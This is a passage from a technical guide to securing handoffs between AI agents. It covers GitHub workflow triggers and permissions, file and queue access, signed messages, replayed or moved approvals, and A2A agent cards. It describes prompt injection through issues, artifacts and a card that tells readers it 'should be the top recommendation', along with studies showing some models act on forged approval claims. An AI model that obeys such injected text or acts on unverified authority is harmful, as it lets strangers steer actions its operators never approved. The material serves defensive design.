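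GitHub gave maintainers several ways to limit public access in 2026. In February, it let them turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a limit on open pull requests from users without write access (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026). Late that month, it added a setting that allows only users with write access to create issues (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). Since August, users with the Triage role can also create issues when that setting is on (GitHub, *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026).

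These settings control who can create an issue or a pull request, but they don't by themselves stop strangers from commenting on existing ones. In the worked example, the maintainers discarded both pull requests and comments from outsiders before the release agent could see them. The February setting would replace only the filter on pull requests. To restrict comments too, someone with Write access can lock individual conversations, or someone with Maintain access can limit interactions across the repository. These controls do little to protect the issue tracker of a project that wants bug reports from the public.

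Anyone with the Read role can edit a public repository's wiki, unless someone with the Maintain role has restricted who can edit it. If the coding agent looks up the project's conventions in the wiki, the diagram needs to show the wiki as a separate element.

### Bots and workflow tokens

A workflow is an automated job on a code-hosting platform that starts when an event occurs, such as a new issue. The triage agent would probably run on Actions, GitHub's service for running workflows. Each run receives a temporary credential called GITHUB_TOKEN. The workflow's permissions determine whether the token can write to issues, pull requests or code.

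Every workflow that uses this token posts under the name github-actions, so if the triage agent and the coding agent both use it, their comments have the same author.

According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, most events that a workflow causes with GITHUB_TOKEN do not start further workflows, which prevents endless loops. If the triage agent uses the token to label an issue as ready, the label will therefore not start the coding agent. When a workflow opens or updates a pull request with the token, the resulting test runs wait until someone with write access approves them. RunsOn, a vendor of machines for running workflows, says this approval step began in June 2026.

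Two events, workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch, are exempt. Programs use them to start workflows deliberately. A repository_dispatch event can carry up to 65,535 characters of data, enough for a long task description, so agents can also use it as a channel. The other common way around the limit is to give the agent a personal access token or its own GitHub App, which is a software account whose permissions are chosen at installation. An app gives the agent a distinct name, which makes its messages easier to trace, but it also lets one agent's output start the next agent without anyone approving the step.

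### What author_association reports

When an issue or comment starts a workflow, the event data includes an author_association field, which describes the author's relationship to the repository. Workflow developers often use it to decide whose requests an agent should act on. GitHub defines the field's values as follows.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OWNER | Owns the repository |
| MEMBER | Belongs to the organisation that owns it |
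| COLLABORATOR | Has received an invitation to collaborate on it |
| CONTRIBUTOR | Has previously committed to it |
| FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR | Has not previously committed to it |
| FIRST_TIMER | Has not previously committed to anything on GitHub |
| MANNEQUIN | Placeholder for an unclaimed user |
| NONE | No association |

Apart from OWNER, none of these values establishes what the author may do. An organisation member or a collaborator may have only Read access to the repository, and a contributor may be someone who fixed a typo years ago. A workflow that accepts owners, members and collaborators may therefore take instructions from people who cannot push code themselves, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

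The field can also understate someone's standing. Organisation membership is private by default, according to GitHub's *Organization membership*. As a result, one review tool blocked maintainers' own pull requests as external, because GitHub reported the maintainers as CONTRIBUTOR (cbeaulieu-gt, 2026, *fix(pr-review): API-fallback collaborator check + authorized_users input*). The fix was to use GitHub's API as a fallback to check whether the person was a collaborator. *First-contribution autolabeler* worked around another suspected bug, in which first-time contributors appear as NONE.

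Both errors keep out people who should get in, which is the safer way to fail. But a maintainer who finds their own requests blocked may add CONTRIBUTOR to the accepted list, which admits everyone who has ever had a commit accepted. Checking the person's actual permission level through the API is better.

GitHub built a more elaborate version of this check into Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on Actions. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a ranking much like Biba's integrity levels. The highest level, "merged", covers merged pull requests and commits on the default branch. The levels below it are "approved" for content from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" for content from contributors, and "none" for content from users without any history. The filter removes content below a chosen level before the agent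 sees it. According to GitHub, the minimum is "approved" on public repositories unless the maintainers change it, and "none" on private ones. Maintainers can also raise named users to "approved" or block them.

This is a sensible default for direct writers, but it can miss indirect ones. GitHub's *Example*, a walkthrough of an agent that looks after a repository, lists the github-actions bot among the sources of approved content. If the triage agent quotes a stranger's issue in a comment and posts it under the bot's name, the comment counts as approved even though the issue didn't. The top level has a similar weakness in the example pipeline. Merging normally means a person has endorsed a change, but here the release agent merges whatever passes the tests, and the stranger's text then has the highest rank.

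### Events that start a workflow for an outsider

GitHub (2026) wrote in its security roadmap for Actions that the current mix of events, actors and permissions produces "unclear trust boundaries". A stranger can start some workflows but not others, and the event determines which credentials the run receives. *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a short guide for developers, sets out who can trigger each event. The main cases on a public repository are:

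| Event | What an outsider does to cause it | What the run can receive |
|---|---|---|
| issues | Opens an issue, or edits their own | Token that can write, and secrets |
| issue_comment | Comments on an issue or a pull request | Token that can write, and secrets |
| pull_request | Opens or updates a pull request from a fork | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| pull_request_target | Opens or updates a pull request from a fork | Token that can write, and secrets |
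| workflow_run | Starts another workflow that this one follows | Token that can write, and secrets |
| push | Cannot cause it | Token that can write, and secrets |

The maintainers can reduce a token's permissions in the workflow file, so the last column shows the worst case.

GitHub restricts the pull_request event because it takes the workflow file from the proposed change, so a stranger can rewrite the instructions for the run. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the read-only token, the missing secrets and the approval rules for forks exist to make this safe. A first-time contributor's run may have to wait for a maintainer's approval. GitHub also holds runs it finds suspicious, as TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports.

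With pull_request_target, GitHub takes the workflow from the project's default branch, so it can safely grant the workflow more access. The protection fails when the workflow fetches and runs the stranger's code, for instance by calling a test command the stranger has rewritten. Security researchers call this a pwn request. GitHub responded by scheduling a default block on pull_request_target in all public repositories. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) moved enforcement from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and announced two trial periods of two hours each. Private repositories are exempt, and a project can still allow the event through an explicit policy.

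The block addresses the risk of running a stranger's code, but agents are also at risk from reading it. GitHub tells developers who still need the event to make sure the fetched code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". That is enough for a script that counts changed lines, but a coding agent that inspects the same files may follow an instruction in a comment. The block also doesn't cover the issues and issue_comment events, which would normally start the triage agent.

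A stranger can't apply a label to an existing issue, but a project's issue templates can add labels automatically when someone opens a new one. GitHub's *Trigger a workflow* notes that opening an issue with two labels fires two "labeled" events as well as the "opened" one. So if the coding agent starts on any "labeled" event, a stranger may be able to start it by choosing the right template. A workflow that treats labels as approval should check which label was applied and who applied it.

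The push event carries a different risk because it starts workflows from unmerged branches. If the maintainers store the publishing token as an ordinary repository secret, anyone with Write could push a branch containing a new workflow that uses it. The coding agent could then publish a package without involving the release agent. GitHub requires an extra permission before an app can change workflow files, and withholding it stops the agent from adding such a workflow. The agent could still use the token if an existing workflow runs the branch's code with the secret available. In the earlier calculation, the release agent was the registry's only direct writer, but with the token stored this way, everyone who can push may be one too.

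By default, every user with write access can trigger workflows. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes rules that let an administrator limit triggering to chosen people, roles or apps, and separately limit which events can trigger a workflow. GitHub has since made the feature generally available.

Restricting who can start a run doesn't restrict whose text the agent reads during it. If the maintainers ran the triage agent on an hourly schedule, no stranger could start it, but it would still read every issue posted since the last run. The public could therefore still write to its input.

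### Directories on a shared server

If the task folder is a directory on a Unix or Linux server, each file in it has separate read, write and execute permissions for its owner, a group and everybody else. The directory has the same permissions, but they have different meanings. Read permission allows someone to list the names inside, execute permission allows them to reach the files, and write and execute permission together allow them to add, rename and remove entries.

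Consequently, permission to change a file and permission to replace it are separate. Suppose the triage agent saves `task-17.md` so that only the agent itself can write to it, but the coding agent and a maintenance script can both write to the directory. The script cannot change a word of the file. It can, however, do the following:

1. Delete `task-17.md`, or rename it, which requires no permission on the file.
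2. Create a new file named `task-17.md` with different contents.

When the coding agent next opens that name, it reads the script's version. D(c) for the folder must therefore include everyone who can write to the folder, even if every file in it is read-only. Windows has an equivalent folder permission, "Delete subfolders and files", which allows deletion even when a file's own permissions forbid it.

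The sticky bit, a directory setting, prevents this by letting only a file's owner, the directory's owner or the system administrator delete or rename the file. Unix systems use it on `/tmp`, where every user can write, so that users can't remove each other's files. But anyone who can write to the directory can still create tasks there, and anyone with write permission on a file can still change its contents. The coding agent could therefore rewrite any task file that it has permission to mark as finished.

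Write access to the directories above the task folder matters too. Someone who can write to the parent directory can rename the task folder and create another in its place, unless the parent has the sticky bit set.

The server records each file's owner, usually the account that created it, but not who last changed it. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so a maintainer who corrects a typo may become the owner of the triage agent's task. The owner can also set the file's modification time to any value. Earlier versions disappear unless the maintainers keep backups or put the folder under version control.

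NFS is a common protocol for sharing directories between Unix machines. Under its traditional security setting, the client machine sends the user ID and the server accepts it without checking. An administrator on any permitted client can therefore act as the triage agent's account.

### Folders in a cloud drive

Cloud drives attach permissions to people and links. In Google Drive, a person can be a viewer, commenter or editor of a folder, and an editor can add files and change existing ones. Google Drive has no equivalent of the sticky bit to let several people add tasks while protecting each person's tasks from the others.

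Access to a folder normally extends to everything inside it. If the maintainers put the task folder inside a general project folder, everyone who can edit the project folder can also edit the tasks, including anyone invited years earlier for unrelated work, such as designing a logo. A file moved into a shared folder also gains that folder's editors.

More people can gain write access to a shared folder without the owner noticing. By default, editors can invite more editors, although the owner can turn this off. If the owner shares the folder with a mailing group, whoever manages the group can add and remove writers. If a link allows anyone to edit, everyone who obtains it can write to the folder directly, including people who find the link in a forwarded email or a public chat log. Drive can't always identify these people and may show their edits to a document as anonymous.

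Google Drive allows two files in one folder to have the same name. If someone adds a second `task-17.md`, coding agent software that looks up tasks by name may open either file. Looking up the file by its permanent identifier avoids this problem.

Drive keeps old versions of files, which makes it much better than an ordinary directory. For uploaded files such as plain text, it may discard old versions after 30 days or 100 newer versions unless someone marks them to keep, so a busy task file could lose its early history within days.

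### Amazon SQS

Amazon Simple Queue Service (SQS) holds messages until a program collects them. If the example project used it, the triage agent would send each task as a message, and the coding agent's software would receive the message, do the work and delete it.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, decides who may send by consulting two kinds of policy. One is attached to the queue and states who may do what with it. The other is attached to a user or role, an identity that programs can assume temporarily. A queue policy statement might read:

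```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "111122223333"},
  "Action": "sqs:SendMessage",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:sqs:us-east-1:444455556666:tasks"
}
```

It allows the AWS account numbered 111122223333 to send messages to a queue named `tasks` in account 444455556666.

Within a single account, a user or role can send to a queue if either its own policy or the queue policy allows it and no policy explicitly denies it. An analyst who reads only the queue policy will therefore miss every user and role whose own policy allows sending. Many accounts have a few roles, typically for deployment or maintenance, that can do anything with any queue, and these are all direct writers.

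Sending a message from another account requires permission from both accounts. The statement above gives the queue owner's permission to account 111122223333 as a whole, so that account's administrators choose which of their users and roles may send. They can add a writer without telling the queue's owner. Naming one role in the statement gives the owner more control, although the other account still decides who may assume the role. AWS does not let an outside account change the queue's policy, even if that account has permission to send.

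Other AWS services can also send messages, which can create a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. For example, the maintainers might allow Amazon's storage service to post a message whenever a file arrives. If the policy names the service but not the particular storage bucket or account, another AWS customer may be able to configure their own bucket to send notifications to the queue. AWS offers conditions on the source account and source resource to prevent this.

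Whoever reads a message can find out who sent it by requesting its SenderId attribute. AWS fills this in, so the sender can't simply enter someone else's. For a user, it contains the user's identifier, and for a role, the role's identifier followed by a session name. The caller often picks the session name, so if two agents share a role, only the role's identifier is reliable. When a message arrives through Amazon's notification service, SenderId identifies that service rather than whoever published the notification.

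The attribute is useful only if somebody checks it. If the software passes just the body of the message to the coding agent, the only sender name the model receives is whatever the sender wrote there.

Nobody can edit a message in the queue, but a principal with permission to receive, delete and send messages can replace one with a changed copy. The copy's SenderId will then show that principal instead of the triage agent. A file edited in place in a directory has no equivalent field showing who changed it. SQS keeps no copy of a deleted message, and it discards undeleted messages after four days by default and fourteen at most. AWS can log who sent each message, but only if the account's administrators turn this on.

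### Writers that are easy to miss

Build jobs can pass artifacts to more trusted jobs. An artifact is a file that a workflow run saves for later use, such as a test report. GitHub (2020) introduced the workflow_run event partly so that a second workflow could pick up artifacts from a pull request's run, analyse them and post comments with a more powerful token. The pull request's run may contain a stranger's code, so the stranger can choose the report's contents. GitHub now advises treating such artifacts as untrusted data. If the second workflow gives the report to an agent, the stranger can write to that agent's input without posting a comment.

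Caches, which save downloaded or compiled files between runs, carry the same risk but are harder to notice. A run that can write to the default branch's cache can leave files there for a later, more privileged run to pick up. GitHub therefore gives pull_request_target workflows read-only access to that cache unless they opt out, and recommends filling the cache from trusted events such as a push.

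Integrations often copy text into an issue tracker from places with looser rules about who can write. A support tool might turn every email to a help address into an issue, or a chat app might let staff save a customer's message as an issue. The integration's account is then listed as the issue's author, even though anyone who can email the help address can write to the tracker. On a private repository, this can defeat GitHub's own filter, which treats all items there as approved. A stranger's text can also enter a restricted tracker when a maintainer transfers an issue from a public repository.

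Administrators can write almost anywhere, whether or not they appear in a project's list of members. The owners of a GitHub organisation have admin access to all its repositories, a server's administrator can change any file on it, and an AWS administrator can grant themselves permission to send messages to a queue. The company behind an installed GitHub App holds a key that lets it act with the app's permissions, so an attacker who broke into the company could use that key to write to the project.

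Former staff may keep access through credentials that don't belong to any one person. A deploy key gives access to a single repository, and anyone who has a copy can still use it after leaving the organisation. GitHub displays the name of the administrator who verified the key when someone pushes with it, which can mislead investigators. AWS access keys work until somebody disables them, and an editing link to a cloud folder still works after everyone who received it has left. Maintainers should replace shared credentials when anyone who held them leaves.

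File permissions and the sticky bit don't protect two agents that share a Unix account from each other, because the account owns both agents' files. A synchronised cloud folder creates a similar problem on laptops, where any program running under the account of someone with edit access, including a personal coding assistant, can change a task file. Giving each of the three agents its own account takes little work and makes both D(c) and the recorded identities more informative.

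The table sets out the ordinary writers of each channel. Administrators can usually do more than it shows.

| Channel | Who can create | Who can edit | Who can delete | Identity recorded | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue, public repository | Anyone with an account, by default | Author, Write | Admin | Author and editors | Edits, though Write can remove old versions |
| Issue, private repository | Read | Author, Write | Admin | Author and editors | Edits, though Write can remove old versions |
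| Comment | Same people as for issues, by default | Author, Write | Author, Write | Author and editors | Edits, but not the text of deleted comments |
| Pull request from a fork | Anyone with an account (public) or Read (private), by default | Author, Write | Nobody in the project, though people can close it | Author and editors | Commits and edits to the description |
| Branch | Write | Write, unless protected | Write, unless protected | Account that pushed, or an administrator for a deploy key | Commits, unless someone overwrites them |
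| Workflow artifact | Any run, including one for a fork | Nobody, but a run can replace it | Write | The run that saved it | None after it expires |
| Directory without the sticky bit | Anyone who can write to the directory | Anyone the file's permissions allow; anyone who can write to the directory can replace it | Anyone who can write to the directory | File's owner | None |
| Directory with the sticky bit | Anyone who can write to the directory | Anyone the file's permissions allow | Owner of the file or directory | File's owner | None |
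| Google Drive folder | Editors | Editors | Editors can remove a file; its owner can delete it | Account, or anonymous for some link users | Recent versions |
| SQS queue | Principals that either policy allows, or both policies across accounts | Nobody, though some can replace a message | Principals with permission to receive and delete | SenderId | None after deletion |

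## Forged, altered and replayed handoffs, and what authentication proves

Permission rules determine who can write to the task folder. They don't show which of those writers produced a particular file, or whether anyone has changed it since. For that, the coding agent's software needs some form of authentication. Suppose the triage agent saves this file after reading issue 412:

```
task: 17
from: triage-agent
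issue: 412
priority: 2
file: parser.py
request: Fix the crash on empty input.
```

An attacker can misuse the file, or the issue and the approval behind it, in at least five ways. The table pairs each with the check that stops it. A message authentication code (MAC) and a digital signature are short codes that software computes from a message and a secret key. Channel identity is the name that the folder or queue records for the writer.

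| Attack | What stops it | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A new file with a false sender name | Channel identity, MAC or signature | Expiry time and single-use number, which the forger can invent |
| A changed field in a genuine file | MAC or signature | Channel identity |
| An old file submitted again | Single-use number, or an expiry time once it has passed | MAC, signature, sometimes channel identity |
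| A valid approval moved to another task | Binding to the task and a content hash | MAC, signature, expiry time |
| An issue edited after a maintainer approved it | Content hash recorded with the approval | Every check on who gave the approval |

### A false sender and a changed field

The `from` line is ordinary text, so anyone who can create a file in the folder can claim to be the triage agent. The coding agent's software should ignore it and check the channel identity, which is the file's owner on a shared server or the SenderId in Amazon's queue service. This works only if the triage agent has an account to itself and the server doesn't accept whatever user ID a client machine sends. A MAC or signature requires neither condition, because it is attached to the file and can't be computed without the key.

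An edit to a genuine file is harder to notice. If a maintenance script has permission to change `task-17.md`, it can replace `parser.py` with `build.sh` in the text, and the file's owner will still be the triage agent. A MAC or signature exposes the edit if it covers the whole file. If it covers only the `request` line, the script can still change the file name, the priority or the issue number without being detected.

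### An old file and a borrowed approval

Suppose the coding agent completes task 17, and the maintainers later undo the fix because it broke something else. Somebody then puts the old file back in the folder. The triage agent's wording is unchanged, so the file's MAC or signature is still valid. Channel identity may not detect the replay either. If finished tasks go into a `done` folder on the same disk, anyone who can write to both folders can move the file back without changing its owner.

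An expiry time in the signed part limits how long the old file stays usable. A single-use number, or nonce, stops the replay altogether, because the coding agent's software records each number it accepts and refuses any it has seen before. The software would have to keep these numbers forever if files never expired, but with a one-week expiry it can discard those more than a week old. It must check and record each number in a single step, or two copies that arrive together might both pass.

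Repeats also happen without an attacker. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), agents using Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for sending tasks between agents, must try to deliver each notification at least once and may deliver it twice. Ghumare advises developers to write handlers that can process a repeat without redoing the work, which a record of used numbers would make possible.

An attacker can also misuse a genuine approval by moving it to another task. Suppose the maintainers must approve any change to the build script, and a maintainer does this by signing a separate file that contains only the word "approved" and a date. Before the coding agent uses the approval for task 17, an attacker copies the file to task 23, which adds a new dependency. The signature is genuine and the approval hasn't expired, but the maintainer never approved task 23.

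The remedy is to bind the approval to what the maintainer approved. The signed text should name the task, the repository and the permitted action, and include a content hash of the task file. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. The approval for task 17 is then invalid for task 23, and for task 17 itself if anyone has reworded it.

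### An issue edited after approval

The last attack in the table needs no access to the folder. A maintainer reads issue 412 and applies an "approved" label. The stranger who opened the issue can still edit it, and adds a line asking for a change to the build script. The coding agent then reads the edited issue. The label did come from the maintainer, but the maintainer approved only the earlier text.

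Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. To prevent it, the maintainers' software can store a hash of the issue with the approval. When the coding agent starts, its software fetches the issue once, checks that its hash matches the stored one, and passes that same copy to the model. If the model then uses a tool to open the issue again, it may read text that was edited after the check.

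The hash has to cover everything the agent will read, including the title and comments, so a new comment should either cancel the approval or stay out of the agent's input. The hash also has to come from the version the maintainer saw. If a workflow computes it when the label arrives, the approved text will include any edit made while the maintainer was still reading the page. It's simpler to copy the issue into a file that only maintainers can write to, have the maintainer read the copy, and give the coding agent nothing else.

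### Shared keys and separate keys

A MAC uses one secret key, k, for both making and checking the code. The sender computes t = MAC(k, m) from the message m and attaches t. The receiver recomputes MAC(k, m) and compares the result with t. A signature uses a pair of keys. The sender computes s = Sign(sk, m) with a private key, sk, and anyone can check s with the matching public key, pk, which can't be used to make new signatures.

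The difference matters when several agents hold the same key. If all three agents in the example hold k, the coding agent and the release agent can each check a task file from the triage agent, but either can also write one that nobody could distinguish from the triage agent's. A valid code therefore shows only that one of the key holders produced the file. This still prevents the maintenance script from forging a task file, but the maintainers can't use the code to determine which agent to investigate.

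If each pair of agents has its own key, the coding agent can use a valid code to confirm that a file came from the triage agent, the only other holder of that key. Maintainers who check the file later can't rule out the coding agent as easily, because it holds the same key. The number of keys also grows quickly, since n agents need n(n − 1)/2, which is 3 for three agents and 45 for ten. With signatures, ten agents need ten key pairs, and anyone with the public keys can tell whose key signed a file.

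Signatures lose this advantage if agents share a private key or run under one account where each can read the other's key file. The signing software should also keep the key out of the model's reach. Even then, if the software signs any text the model submits, an injected instruction can cause the model to write a malicious message and get it signed.

A secret token sent alongside a message is weaker than either. It stays the same whatever the message contains, so anyone who sees it once can attach it to a message of their own. Where A2A agents use such tokens for notifications, Ghumare recommends issuing a separate token for each registration and replacing tokens regularly.

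### ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication

OWASP's late-2025 list of the ten main risks to agent applications includes these attacks under ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as agent messages that lack authentication or protection and so allow spoofing. The security company Tenable (2025) adds interception and describes attackers misdirecting entire clusters of agents.

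The forged, altered and replayed task files fit ASI07 well. The edited issue fits less well because nobody interferes with a message between agents. An injection that the triage agent copies into a genuine task file hardly fits at all. Both are closer to ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. A team that signs every handoff could reasonably report progress on ASI07 even though a stranger's issue can still steer its coding agent.

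The evidence for ASI07 also looks thinner than the evidence for some of the other risks on the list. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present all ten as risks early adopters have already experienced. They name an example for six of them, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking, but none for ASI07.

### What a signed A2A agent card authenticates

Suppose the maintainers replace their coding agent with one run by an outside company. Their triage agent could find and instruct it through A2A, a protocol that Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026 with signed agent cards. An agent card is a file, usually at a fixed address on the provider's website, that lists an agent's name, skills, web addresses and accepted login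 methods.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing optional. A provider that signs a card does the following:

1. Leave out the `signatures` field and certain fields that still have their default values.
2. Put the rest into a standard form, with the field names in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
3. Write a header that names the signing algorithm and the key.
4. Sign the header and the card together.

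The client repeats the first two steps, obtains the public key and checks the signature. The standard form is necessary because two programs may write the same data with the fields in a different order, and a signature made for one version would not match the other. The maintainers would face the same problem if their software rewrote task files in a new layout.

A signature on a card is useful even when an encrypted web connection already authenticates the server at the other end. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, the signature travels with the card. It therefore still protects a card that someone has cached, saved to disk or passed through a registry.

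The header may include a web address for the public key. If the client trusts whatever address it finds there, an attacker can write a false card, sign it with a new key and give the address of that key, and the check will succeed. The specification also allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys, which prevents this for providers they already know. The specification doesn't list an expiry date among the header fields, so an old card with a valid signature should keep passing the check until the provider retires the key.

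The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare is more careful in a guide on the foundation's website, writing that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish identity. The maintainers can verify that a key holder published exactly this card, but they must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

The card's signature doesn't cover the tasks that agents exchange afterwards. A2A protects those with encrypted connections and with credentials that the client sends with every request. Neither protects a task once the receiving software has saved it in a folder. If the outside company's software saves task 17 as a plain file, another program there can alter it as easily as the maintenance script could.

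In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that remain when every agent follows the protocol and turns on every optional protection, including signed cards. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. From this they generated 17 candidate weaknesses and kept 11 after automated checks and their own review. Three of the 11 show what can go wrong even when every sender is authentic.

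- **Unattested skills.** A card's signature confirms who published the card, not whether the agent has the skills it advertises. An agent can claim a sensitive specialism, receive confidential data for a task and return invented results.
- **Lost identity.** Each agent authenticates only its immediate caller. When agent A passes a user's task to B and B passes it to C, C has no record of the user. If C asks for a login to some other service, the request travels back up the chain without saying which agent needs it, and a malicious B can collect the credential on the way.
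- **Borrowed context.** A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, but the protocol doesn't tie the identifier to the client that created it. Another authenticated client that knows the identifier can add a task to the conversation, and may get back an answer based on someone else's data.

Borrowed context is much like the approval moved from task 17 to task 23, since a genuine message is used in the wrong place. Lotfi and colleagues propose that servers bind each context to its creator. They also propose a signed token to address lost identity, which carries the original requester and the chain of delegation from agent to agent.

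These findings are about the specification, and a careful developer can add the missing checks. The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors. But they also built machine-checked models of these three weaknesses, and in each model the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections and failed once they added the proposed fix. The protocol's steering committee is working with them on the two most severe weaknesses, lost identity and borrowed context.

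A signed card can also contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people labelled each card from its text alone and settled on 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a crypto-analysis agent called Einstein and stated that it "should be the top recommendation" for such tools, text that a signature would have authenticated along with the rest of the card.

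Outright attacks through cards seem rare so far, though the sample is small. The annotators couldn't test whether any agent had its advertised skills, so a plausible lie would have counted as benign. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested how well language models check cards. On the cards from the internet, GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign ones, which would make it useless for deciding automatically which agents to work with.

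### Three graphs for one pipeline

A pipeline needs rules for who can deliver a message, who can authorise an action and who can carry it out, and these are easy to confuse. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw a separate graph for each. In their example of a $100 expense claim, a relay may deliver a signed approval without having the right to sign one, and the payment still requires an agent to request it and a tool to accept the proof.

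For an action x, such as publishing a package, the three structures are:

- **Communication, G_C.** An arrow from u to v means that u can deliver messages to v. In the example, arrows run from the triage agent to the coding agent and on to the release agent.
- **Authorisation, G_A.** This lists the qualified sets of signers, 𝒬ₓ. Each set Q in 𝒬ₓ contains principals whose joint signatures are enough to authorise x.
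- **Execution, G_E.** An arrow from v to x means that v can request x. Each arrow is either guarded, so that the tool checks a proof before acting, or unguarded.

Surapani and colleagues' two graphs, one for authority and one for content flow, overlap with the first two. The execution graph also shows whether anything checks authority at the moment of action. In the example pipeline, the release agent's arrow to the package registry currently has no such check. The agent holds the token and can publish whenever its model issues the command.

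On a guarded arrow, the tool applies this rule to a proof π:

Verifyₓ(π) = 1 if and only if Bindₓ(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ ∃Q ∈ 𝒬ₓ : Q ⊆ S(π)

Bind requires the signatures to cover this claim, object, version, scope and action. It would reject an approval taken from another task and, if the version identifies the exact text, an approval for an issue that someone has since edited. Fresh checks the time limits. S(π) is the set of different principals with valid signatures in the proof, so one principal who signs three times counts once. The last condition requires those signers to include at least one qualified set. A time limit alone would let someone reuse a proof until it expired. The formula has no separate term for a single-use number to prevent this, but the gate in the experiments also checked for replays.

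### The authority cut

How many signers would an attacker have to control to get a false claim through this check? Zhu and colleagues call the answer the authority cut:

κ_A(x) = min { |Q| : Q ∈ 𝒬ₓ }

The cut is the size of the smallest qualified set. If either maintainer, M₁ or M₂, can approve a release alone, the qualified sets are {M₁} and {M₂}, so the cut is 1 and one stolen key is enough. If a release instead needs any two signatures from M₁, M₂ and the triage agent, T, the qualified sets are {M₁, M₂}, {M₁, T} and {M₂, T}. Each has two members, so the cut is 2. An attacker with only one key then can't construct a valid proof, however many messages they send or agents they persuade to relay them.

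The cut is a worst-case count and does not capture some differences that matter in practice. A two-of-three rule and a rule that requires both maintainers each have a cut of 2, but an attacker can steal any of three pairs of keys under the first and only one pair under the second. Similarly, if any one of ten people can approve a release, the attacker has ten times as many keys to target as with a single approver, but the cut is still 1.

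It also assumes, as Zhu and colleagues state, that signers control their own keys, that nobody can forge or share a signature, and that honest signers don't sign false claims without support. If the two maintainers keep their keys in the same password manager, one break-in may yield both. One person with several accounts can look like two signers. Replay or a compromised verifier would also break the bound. The cut means little unless every route to the action passes through the gate, because a copy of the publishing token in another workflow would bypass it.

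### Tests on four models

Zhu and colleagues tested parts of this scheme on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. They wrote synthetic tasks in which a model receives a claim, such as that somebody has approved an expense. The model can request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Most tasks came in pairs with the same visible text, but the claim was true in one version and false in the other. A model couldn't tell which version it had, so acting more often on both would show greater reliance on the claim, not better judgement.

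The test of the gate used 48 tasks and gave each model 240 false claims with invalid proofs.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are there because the gate was ordinary software that rejected every invalid proof. They are no evidence that such gates are easy to build or hard to bypass. The middle column is more informative, since it shows that without the gate, two of the four models would have taken the action more than half the time. After each of the gate's 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the model up-to-date information about the true state, and it chose a safe step every time. That is reassuring about how models recover from a refusal, but only when they are given the correct information first.

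Another test added ten kinds of flaw or misleading cue to the proofs. Only one, replaying a stale proof, reduced requests substantially in at least three models. The drop was 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. Models can detect an old date in the text, but not a bad signature that only the tool can check. Llama mostly ignored the date, so software should do the expiry check on task 17.

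Identity cues moved the models in different directions, but a signed delegation of authority raised requests for both. In a study of 24 tasks, with usable results from Claude and Nemotron, the delegation raised requests on false claims by 33.3 to 41.7 points for Claude and 33.3 to 37.5 for Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by about as much. The treatment combined a verified identity with a grant of authority, so it can't show which one the models responded to.

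A later study of 60 tasks presented identity cues without granting any authority. These are the shares of false claims on which each model requested the action:

| Cue with the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Authoritative wording | 0.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Stale or out-of-scope identity | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
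| Metadata unrelated to authority | 0.0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity made Nemotron stop acting on any claim, true or false. Irrelevant metadata in the same format, intended as a neutral control, made it act more. It's unclear what Nemotron was responding to, but its behavior didn't reflect a sensible understanding of identity. A stale or out-of-scope identity cut Llama's requests by about half. Otherwise, Llama nearly always acted and Claude never did, so the other cues had little room to show an effect. On this evidence, adding "verified sender" to the coding agent's prompt would have unpredictable effects.

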